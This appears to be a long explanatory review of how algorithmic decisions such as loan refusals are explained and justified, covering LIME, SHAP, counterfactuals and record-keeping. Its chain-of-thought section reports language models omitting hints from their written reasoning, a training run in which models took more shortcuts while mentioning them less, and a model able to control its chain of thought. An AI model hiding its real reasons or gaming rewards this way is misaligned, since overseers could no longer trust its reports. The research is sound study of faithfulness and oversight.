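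People are also good at inventing reasons. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer might decide that such people take more initiative, but that sensible-sounding explanation could be wrong. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had been in the snow, and had to look it up. They suspect that the explanation would have been just as convincing the other way round.

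"The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines" concludes that explanations have to deal with two separate problems. A model is inscrutable if people cannot understand its rules, and nonintuitive if they understand the rules but cannot see why those are the rules. A clearer description of the model helps only with inscrutability. To find out why the model has its rules, people need to know how its developers built it and what they were trying to achieve.

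A lending decision depends on what the developers chose to predict and on how the lender uses the prediction. A lender that wants to avoid losses might predict the chance of default, while one that wants to maximize profit might predict the profit from each applicant. These two models could lead to different decisions about the same applicant. Even when lenders predict the same thing, one might automatically refuse everyone with more than a 50% chance of default, while a local credit union might ask a loan officer to review anyone between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could even use an accurate model to find people in poorly served areas who would accept an unfairly high interest rate. An explanation of the model would not reveal this misuse, because the model itself would be working correctly.

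Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to record their choices, including the options they rejected and their reasons. A public body could publish this record as an impact statement, like those US agencies prepare on environmental effects, and invite comments on a draft. A company might keep its record private until a lawsuit or audit forced the company to disclose it.

The refused applicant might learn from such a record why the lender set its limit at $50,000. But documentation has limited use when nobody understands a correlation. The developers of the skin cancer model could describe how they checked their data, but not why skin cancer mattered, and the hospital would need further tests to decide whether to rely on the model.

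### Regulators and individuals

An individual applicant is badly placed to use a record like this because she sees only one decision and probably cannot tell whether the training data is any good. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that institutions should justify their design choices to regulators that have enough information, resources and power to act on what they learn.

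Gillis and Simons base their argument on accountability. They define one party as accountable to another if it has to justify its conduct and may face a penalty when the justification is inadequate. A king who fears a rebellion may treat his subjects better, but he is not accountable to them, because he does not have to justify his conduct. By the same definition, a bank that sends an applicant a clear explanation is not accountable to her if nothing happens when its reasons are bad. Gillis and Simons value explanations only when they help institutions justify themselves. They worry that debates about explaining models distract people from the commercial aims that shaped the models.

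This is a good argument for giving regulators more than applicants get, but it does not show that applicants can manage with less. Regulators can overlook things, and they may have priorities of their own. Gillis and Simons acknowledge that institutions meant to hold the powerful to account can end up hiding abuses, but they set this problem aside.

Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, argues that individual rights and system-wide oversight depend on each other. She distinguishes three concerns about algorithmic decisions: dignitary concerns about people's dignity and autonomy, justificatory concerns about whether the algorithm's reasoning is legitimate, and instrumental concerns about bad results such as error and bias. She thinks only individual rights can fully address the first two. For example, a regulator might halve a bank's error rate without any applicant getting a chance to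 contest the decision about her.

Kaminski wants companies and regulators to share the work of oversight, but she expects this to fail unless the public and the people affected can hold them to account. A regulator might become too friendly with the banks it supervises, for instance, and complaints from refused applicants might be the first sign of this. She also recognises that individual rights and oversight can conflict. A bank might be less frank with a regulator if every applicant could read what it disclosed.

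Her model is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which includes both individual rights and tools for overseeing whole systems. *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR* argues that the law's impact assessments could link the two by supplying several layers of explanation, including general information about an algorithm and explanations for particular groups. Mike (2026) also concludes that explainable AI is necessary for contesting decisions under the GDPR, but insufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight.

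### Understanding the decision to deploy

Deploying an AI system is itself a single decision, and the person who makes it should be able to explain it. Barrett and colleagues worry that safety cases no longer prove that anyone understands the system, so in August 2026 they proposed that decision-makers write a statement of their own understanding.

The statement covers the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the purpose of the decision, and the reasons for facing this decision rather than another. The decision-maker has to show that she can reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. The manager who approves the lender's model might have to say which parts of its assurance case would fail if unemployment doubled. An assessor could also ask her to defend the case without help from AI, or to find the flaw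 in a plausible argument written by an AI system.

Nobody can grasp every detail of a complex system, so the manager may rely on other people's understanding if she states where she does so and why she trusts them. She also has to list what she does not understand and say whether her decision depends on it. She need not know how a verifier works if only its result matters. But the default rate in the assurance case depends on the lender's expectation that next year's applicants will resemble last year's. If she cannot say why the lender expects this, she should find out, rely on someone she has good reason to trust, or withhold her approval.

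Barrett and colleagues spent twelve weeks developing an example in which they played the experts and decision-makers at a fictional robotics company. The company initially wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 model throughout its business. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which roughly means secretly working against the people in charge of it. But that case covered only Google's internal use. Barrett and colleagues also took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion of harm, whereas the company wanted to keep its losses below $10 million.

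The team could not fix these problems, so it narrowed the plan to a coding agent for product developers and asked only whether to invest in more controls and evidence before deploying anything. When the team compared its case with official British advice on insider threats, it also noticed that it had overlooked the possibility of an AI system influencing employees.

The exercise shows how a demand for understanding can improve a decision before it does any damage. It is weak evidence that the method would work in a real company, where managers would have commercial reasons to claim that they understood enough. The exercise also included no comparison with a team preparing an ordinary safety case. The method does little for the refused applicant, because it requires the manager to explain why she approved the model but doesn't require anyone to explain why a particular person was refused.

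### What a record of one decision must preserve

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) considers what an organisation should keep about a single decision. Organisations usually keep the evidence and the result, but often lose the step between them, such as which rule someone applied and what the result did not establish. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, repeat it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it.

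The proposal, published in November 2026, concerns decisions that are open to dispute. If an agreed rule settles a case mechanically, an ordinary log is enough. But suppose the refused applicant asks for a review because the bank left out her second job, which would bring her income to $52,000. She started it only three months ago, and a loan officer has to decide whether to count it. Brandes thinks that a record must answer ten questions, which the officer might answer like this:

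| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who claimed it? | The applicant claims an income of $52,000 |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | Nobody knows whether the second job will last |
| What was the evidence? | Three payslips and a six-month contract |
| Who decided? | A named loan officer |
| Which rule did she apply, and how? | Count only income likely to last a year; this contract is too short |
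| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | Refusal of this application for a $15,000 loan |
| What does the result not establish? | That the applicant was dishonest or will not repay |
| What must remain true for the result to stand? | The employer has not extended the contract |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The arithmetic, yes; the officer's judgement about the job, no |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | A different officer will review it if she sends a longer contract |

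The applicant could do much more with these answers than with a letter that cited insufficient income. She could ask her employer for a longer contract, or argue that six-month contracts are often renewed.

Software can check whether a record answers each question and whether its dates and names are consistent, but not whether the answers are useful or true. Brandes tested this with invented records about how to label an item of data. In one, Brandes changed a dissenting vote into agreement, and the false record passed every automatic check. A truthful record of a different decision, in which a system had misapplied its own rule, also passed. Brandes counts this record as sufficient even though the decision was wrong, because a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule to the evidence listed.

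Real records can be much less informative. Brandes examined 25 statements, each from a different online platform, in an EU database of decisions to restrict content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had filled in the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". These statements show that an organisation can complete a form without giving a reason, although the sample is small and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades.

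To find out whether a record is true, someone has to compare it with evidence the decision-maker did not write. For instance, the bank could check the loan officer's account against its system logs or the applicant's copy of her contract. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, someone changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues recommend would make such changes detectable, but would not stop an officer from writing a false record in the first place. How far anyone can trust an explanation of one decision therefore depends on the process for keeping and checking records.

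### Models simple enough to read

Some of these difficulties disappear if people can read the model itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. The applicant could then read the model's rules to see why the bank refused her, and a regulator could check the same rules for faults that affect everyone. The lender's two limits are about as simple as such a model can be.

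Rudin's case is strongest for structured data (tables of meaningful facts such as income, age and previous convictions). She holds that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on such data, once people have prepared it properly. One of her examples is an alternative to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules produced this alternative from Florida data. Its rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that this model is about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 130 pieces of information.

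A defendant could check every fact that this model uses. He could also object to a court holding his age or sex against him, which would be hard if he didn't know the model used them. But he could not learn from the rules how often they are wrong, or why the developers chose to predict arrests, which partly depend on whom the police decide to stop. An interpretable model therefore still needs testing and a record of how its developers built it. Its great advantage is that its explanation is known to be faithful.

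McDermid and colleagues object that interpretable models are less powerful than many others and might not do the job well enough. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, agree that choosing an interpretable model can mean giving up some accuracy, in medicine and elsewhere, but they would rather accept that loss openly than rely on post-hoc explanations. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. The lender could test both kinds of model on the same past borrowers. If the black box did better, the lender would know how much accuracy it would lose by using a model that applicants could understand.

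This comparison is much harder to make for images and language. Unlike a number in a loan file, a single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short list of rules about pixels would neither find a tumour nor make sense to a doctor. Rudin points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of their training pictures, so a person can see, for example, which bird's beak the model matched. This helps, but the network still judges similarity by calculations that nobody can easily follow.

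Large language models don't have even a partial equivalent that comes close in ability. A lender that uses a language model to read applicants' letters cannot replace it with two limits. But it could use the model only to copy out each applicant's income and debts, ask the applicant to check the figures, and leave the decision to rules that everyone can read.

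## Whether explanations of single decisions are accurate and useful

A lender that needs post-hoc explanations can choose from at least 25 methods. The lender's two limits, an income of at least $50,000 and debt of no more than $10,000, make a good test of these methods because the right answer is already known. The applicant, who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000, would need to meet both limits.

### Three methods and one refused loan

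Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a model in the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula, called a surrogate, to the results. It looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

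Here f is the lender's model, x is the applicant and z is an altered copy of her. L adds up the squared differences between the model's and the surrogate's outputs for each copy. The weight πₓ shrinks as a copy's distance D from the applicant grows, and σ controls how fast. Ω is a penalty that keeps the surrogate short enough to read.

Suppose each copy either keeps the applicant's income or raises it to $60,000, and either keeps her debts or cuts them to $5,000. The model approves only the copy with both changes. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the nearest three copies all count as 0, so a surrogate fitted to them gives income and debts no weight.

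How much adding the fourth copy helps depends on σ. If each change adds 1 to D², the surrogate attributes q / (1 + q) to each change, where q = exp(−1/σ²). This is about 0.02 when σ is 0.5 and about 0.47 when σ is 3. The lender could therefore make her income look irrelevant or important by adjusting σ, which she will never see.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different approach with SHAP, which uses Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats facts about the applicant as the players, and divides up the gap between the model's output for her and its output for a baseline, such as a typical approved customer. It switches the baseline's facts to hers one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over every possible order. The share of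 fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of facts that leaves out i, and n is the number of facts. The term f(S) is the output when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

Two facts can be switched in only two orders. The baseline here is an approved customer who earns $60,000 and owes $5,000. If the income is switched first, the output falls from 1 to 0, and switching the debts then changes nothing. If the debts are switched first, the whole fall is attributed to them. The average is −½ for each fact, so SHAP attributes the refusal equally to income and debts. If the lender had chosen a baseline customer whom it also refused, the two outputs would have been the same and both shares would have been zero.

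Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of their type with three properties: the shares add up to the output they explain, a missing fact gets no share, and a fact's share never falls when the model changes so that the fact contributes more. The proof is a good reason to use Shapley values to divide a total, but it doesn't show that an applicant can use her shares to work out what to do next.

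The third method is the counterfactual search that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It looks for the imaginary person x′ who is closest to the applicant and gets the desired result y′, by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises any x′ that does not get that result, and the search raises λ until x′ is close enough to getting it. The second term keeps x′ near the applicant. For the distance d, they suggest dividing the change in each fact by that fact's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results. This distance favours counterfactuals that change only a few facts, which are easier to understand.

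For the refused applicant, the search returns someone who earns $50,000 and owes $10,000. The result is the same under any sensible measure of distance, because nobody closer to her meets both limits.

The choice of distance matters more if the lender uses its points score (twice income minus three times debt, in tens of thousands of dollars, with a pass mark of 7). The applicant scores 0. If distance is measured relative to how much each quantity typically varies ($15,000 for income and $5,000 for debt), the nearest successful person earns $65,000 and has the same debts as her. If a dollar of income counts the same as a dollar of debt, the nearest one earns $35,000 and owes nothing. Both statements are true, but the first suggests raising her income, while the second suggests mainly paying off her debts.

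Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. They searched for changes that would have given an average prediction to one Black student, who had a grade average of 3.3 and an entrance test score of 28. A search that ignored the different scales of the two numbers returned a grade average of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual American scale, and almost the same test score. After they adjusted for scale, the search returned a grade average of 3.4 and a test score of 33.4. Both searches also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

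Suppose a second lender has the same two limits but refuses only people who fail both. Comparing the two lenders shows what each method can miss.

| Method | First lender: refuses anyone who fails either limit | Second lender: refuses only people who fail both |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, nearest copies only | 0 for income, 0 for debts | −1 for income, −1 for debts |
| SHAP, approved baseline | −½ for income, −½ for debts | −½ for income, −½ for debts |
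| Counterfactual search | Earn $50,000 and owe $10,000 | Earn $50,000 or owe $10,000 |

SHAP gives identical results for the two lenders, although fixing either problem alone would get her approved by the second lender but not by the first. LIME distinguishes between the lenders but, with this setting, suggests that the first ignored her income and debts. The counterfactual gives her the right advice in both cases, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the new figures and seeing whether the model approves her.

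### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One interviewee described a refused loan where one method indicated that a bankruptcy had counted towards refusal and another indicated that it had counted against refusal.

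Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of these words. For a network trained on seven facts about each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. Rankings differed more on a credit dataset with 20 facts per person.

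Some comparisons showed closer agreement. When LIME and SHAP both divided photographs into patches, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the correlation was 0.001 between two other methods, which ranked individual pixels.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual search gave three different accounts of the refused loan because each account was a correct answer to a different question. People can be misled if they treat all of them as answers to "why?". In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

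*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less. This would make data scientists' work easier, but it would also make agreement less informative. When two methods that work differently reach the same result on an ordinary model, their agreement is some evidence for that result, but it is weaker evidence if the developers trained the model to make the methods agree.

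### What an attribution cannot reveal

The two lenders with identical SHAP results are an example of a more general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied the use of attributions to answer simple questions about a model, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. Their theorem covers SHAP and a popular method called Integrated Gradients. Both methods are "complete", meaning that the shares add up to the gap from the baseline, and "linear", which roughly means that if a model only adds up separate effects, each fact's share depends only on its own effect.

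Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two possibilities, that the score rises with income or that it falls. Call her chance of being right in the first case her sensitivity and in the second her specificity, taking for each the model on which she does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

whatever rule she uses to interpret the attribution. A coin toss gives ½ for both, so she can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss.

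The proof relies on the fact that the shares must add up to the gap between the applicant and the baseline, which makes them depend on how the model treats people very unlike her. Bilodeau and colleagues show that someone could change how the model treats those people to produce any share they liked, without changing its behaviour for her and people similar to her. The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to allow this, as most neural networks are. It does not apply to a model that simply adds up weighted facts, which SHAP describes correctly.

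To test whether the worst-case theorem matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one fact at a time by up to a tenth of its range in each direction and measured how the network responded. They then checked whether the attributions would have led someone to the right answer about that response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

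They recommend testing the model directly instead. The lender could run its model on the applicant's file with many different incomes to find out whether a higher income would help. This can take a lot of computation when several facts matter at once. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect more than 90% of the cases in which a model was sensitive to any of ten pixels, with no false alarms. That many runs would take a modest amount of computation for a credit model, and the results would answer the question the applicant asked.

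*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that giving each fact its own share of responsibility for a decision can fail even for very simple models if some of the facts are related. It suggests giving shares to groups of facts instead. The first lender could then attribute the whole refusal to income and debts together, without misleadingly suggesting that each was half responsible. The applicant would still need to know that both have to change.

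In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask for even less from an explanation. What the applicant knows leaves a set of models that the lender might be using, and learning that she was refused rules out some of them. They call an explanation informative if it also rules out some pattern of decisions about other people, even one that differs only for people almost exactly like her.

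Many explanations fail this easy test. If the model might be a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) of any length, SHAP is uninformative, because the tree could have special branches for whichever people the applicant asks about without changing her SHAP values. Counterfactuals are also uninformative for such trees unless the lender guarantees that it has found the nearest one. She then at least knows that the model refuses everyone closer to her than the person the counterfactual describes. Search programs usually can't guarantee that they have found the nearest counterfactual.

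The results are much better for simple models. If the applicant knows that the tree has no more than a few questions, SHAP and counterfactuals are both informative. The lender's two limits amount to a tree with two questions, so the applicant could learn something from either method. Similarly, when Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten words to judge whether a review was positive, it found more than 90% of the words that mattered.

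Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are useful for every case only if the model is already simple. That limits their use on black boxes, and a lender with a simple model could show people the model instead. But the limit depends on what people know, so telling them more about the model could make the explanations more useful. If an independent tester had established that small changes in income never cause large changes in the score, people could learn more from an explanation of one applicant's score about how the model treats applicants like her.

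### Explanations from an interested party

All this assumes that the lender is trying to explain its decision honestly. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where it is not. Developers looking for a fault in their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get, whereas a bank that has refused someone a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it.

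The bank would have many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same person and the same model, and the results differed noticeably on which facts mattered. With a typical black-box model trained on German credit records, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant. A bank could mention one involving an applicant's savings and leave out one involving her age.

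The bank could also choose a different model. Bordt and colleagues used medical data to train two models that agreed on 94% of cases, but SHAP explained some of the shared predictions differently. In the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another, even when the two models agreed about the person. The bank could also choose which group of people SHAP uses as its baseline. In a simple example with two groups, changing the baseline from one group to the whole population moved almost all the attribution from one fact to another.

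The bank could do all of this without lying, because each explanation would be a correct result from a respectable method. An outside examiner would find it hard to say why the bank should have used a different method. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the bank's model should ignore its explanations and test the model directly.

The experiments by Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom a bank would have, but they don't measure how often banks abuse it. Regulators could also reduce that freedom by specifying the method, its settings and the baseline in advance, though they would then have to defend those choices. The advice to test the model directly doesn't help the applicant, who has a letter from the bank but no access to its software. Bordt and colleagues accept that these methods are useful for finding faults in a model when everyone involved wants to find them.

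### When a language model explains itself

Language models seem to offer a way round these problems, because they can write out their reasons. Many produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer or action. If a model wrote that an applicant's debts were too high and then refused the loan, the lender might assume that the debts were the real reason.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' written reasoning accurately explains their answers. They gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

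Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tried a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both.

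The researchers in these tests controlled what influenced the answer, so they could show that a chain of thought left something out. A lender does not have that control with a real application. It could change the applicant's surname and run the model again, for example, but it would first have to suspect that the surname mattered.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested hints that were harder to use and reached a more encouraging result. When a model had to work out the answer from the hint, its written reasoning almost always showed that it had used the hint. A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything about it, but it may need to write down the steps of a long calculation. This is encouraging for people who want to catch a model carrying out a complicated plan, but less reassuring for loan applicants, because a model can act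 on a prejudice about surnames without calculating anything.

Training can also make a chain of thought less faithful. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, describes a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good mark without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The proportion of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

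If those signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Google also looked at a comparable run without the penalty, in which the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this was only one small run. A lender that trained its model to write more acceptable reasons for refusals could easily make the same mistake and end up knowing less about why the model was refusing people.

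Cheng also points out that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro model was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for this ability did not exist yet. The ability makes a chain of thought with no suspicious reasons in it weaker evidence that the model had none, though it doesn't show that the model hid anything.

### Tracing one answer through a model

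Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations instead of relying on what it writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a partial copy of the model out of "features", which are patterns of internal activity that people can often interpret, such as one that responds to mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

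When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph of the model's computation showed features for Texas leading to the answer, Austin. To check this, they replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. An experiment like this is much better evidence than a plausible story because it tests whether changing the supposed cause changes the answer.

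The researchers also found that the model described its own work incorrectly. When it added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the total while another computed the last digit. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that description from people's explanations of arithmetic.

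The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even their successful graphs left out much of what the model was doing, and an expert had to spend time interpreting each one. The method can help researchers who audit whole models, but a success rate of one in four is far too low for a lender that owes every refused applicant an explanation.

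### Whether explanations help the people who read them

An accurate explanation is of little use unless it helps people make better decisions. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations do this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written descriptions and chest X-rays. In some cases the clinicians also saw an AI model's predictions, either alone or with an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

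Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its images often highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, so an alert clinician could notice that something was wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI predictions | +2.9 percentage points |
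| Ordinary AI predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. They were supposed to make a bad model's mistakes visible, but they did not protect patients from it. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way, so training might have helped them. The study also tested only one kind of explanation, and a doctor cannot tell from a highlighted patch of lung that the model was really responding to the patient's age.

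In a later study of skin cancer diagnosis, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) had 116 clinicians examine images of moles. The clinicians did better with the AI's help than without it. Adding explanations in terms that dermatologists use did not significantly improve their diagnoses further, but it made them more confident and more trusting of the system, which is dangerous when the system is wrong.

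Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot, people followed bad advice less often. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, the explanation made little difference. Someone who can run a loan model can easily check a counterfactual about a loan, but a doctor shown a highlighted X-ray still has to read the X-ray to decide whether the highlighted area matters.

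Defenders of explanations reply that even an imperfect one can expose a serious error. Their best evidence comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a program to sort messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers. By chance, 99% of the training messages that contained this word were about atheism. The program correctly classified only 57.3% of a new set of web pages about the two subjects.

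Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a version without many of these misleading words. It did worse on the original test, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. Anyone who went by the original test alone would have picked the wrong program. People recruited online with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the right one after seeing explanations of six messages. In another experiment, similar recruits improved the worse program by deleting words that looked irrelevant. Each improved version took three rounds of deletions and just under 11 minutes in total.

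They also tested whether people would notice that the wolf-and-husky model was relying on snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 suspected that snow affected its answers. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the predictions again without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway, but this is unlikely to account for most of such a large change.

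In these successful cases, unlike in the X-ray study, anybody would recognise the errors once they saw them, and the people looking at the explanations had been asked to judge the model rather than use it to treat a patient. The explanations also did not have to be very accurate. If LIME had exaggerated the importance of the word "Posting", a developer could still have removed the word and tested the program again.

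A refused applicant cannot run that kind of test, but she knows her own circumstances. If the bank's explanation lists a loan she has already repaid among her debts, she can see the mistake even if the method has given her debts the wrong weight. She cannot see it if the explanation leaves her debts out, as LIME's did when it used only the nearest copies.

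## Whether a reliable process justifies trust in a single decision

A lender that can't explain its refusals accurately might offer its test results instead. Suppose one such lender's model is right for 95% of applicants, approving those who would repay and refusing those who would not. It refuses a nurse who moved to the country last year. The lender tells her about the 95% and says its decision is therefore probably right.

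The nurse has a thin credit file, meaning the lender can find few records of her past borrowing. Out of every 10,000 applicants, 400 (4%) have thin files, and the model is right for 240 of them, or 60%. It is right for 9,260 of the other 9,600, or 96.5%. The total is 9,500 correct decisions, so the lender's figure of 95% is accurate. But people with thin files account for 160 of the 500 mistakes, nearly a third. The lender knew the nurse's file was thin, so 60% is a better guide to her case than 95%.

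The lender also knows that it refused her, and its refusals may be wrong more often than its decisions overall, just as most people flagged by an accurate face classifier could be innocent. Thin files aside, suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants would default, and that the model is right about 95% of them and 95% of those who would repay. It then refuses 950 people who would default and 450 who would repay, so only 68% of its refusals are right, compared with 99.4% of its approvals.

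### Choosing the group

The nurse belongs to other groups too. Suppose the lender tests the model on 2,000 people whose outcomes it knows, and the model is right for 97% of the nurses. Only five people in the test are nurses with thin files, and the model is right for four of them. That is 80%, but with so few people a 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to more than 99%. The lender could quote her 95%, 60%, 97% or 80%, and each figure would be correct for some group that includes her.

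Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of cases in which someone measures an error rate to apply to a single case. The problem is often considered fatal to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies in groups of events. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the main rival views also face it, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor may call a patient's 10% risk a degree of belief, but she still has to decide which facts about the patient it should reflect.

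Using the narrowest group available, though an obvious answer, leaves few people in the group. The narrowest possible group contains only the nurse, whose outcome nobody knows yet. *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that a class with one member is no longer a class in any useful sense, because it has lost the generality that made it informative.

A narrow group is not always relevant either. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, described how a white woman at his Washington club handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so she may have thought he was probably an attendant. But she relied on his race when his clothes were much better evidence, since every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not.

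The problem is less serious for a lender's decisions taken together. Suppose two models fit the lender's records equally well but disagree about 1,000 applicants. One puts their average default risk at 10% and the other puts it at 30%. Whatever share of these people default, at least one model must be wrong by ten percentage points or more. The lender can find out which one, correct it, and look for the next group on which the models disagree. Each correction makes a model more accurate, so the process has to end. The lender needs something like 34,000 cases to bring two reasonably good models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of applicants.

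A large lender could manage that, so it doesn't have to accept two equally well-supported models that disagree about many people. But the models could still disagree about one applicant in twenty, and those applicants seem likely to include people with unusual files. Two models can also both be wrong about the nurse, even if they agree.

### The generality problem

Reliabilists, who judge a belief by the reliability of the process behind it, have the same difficulty. A process can be reliable over one range of cases and unreliable over another. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes Buijsman's view that judging a process's reliability requires a method for choosing the range.

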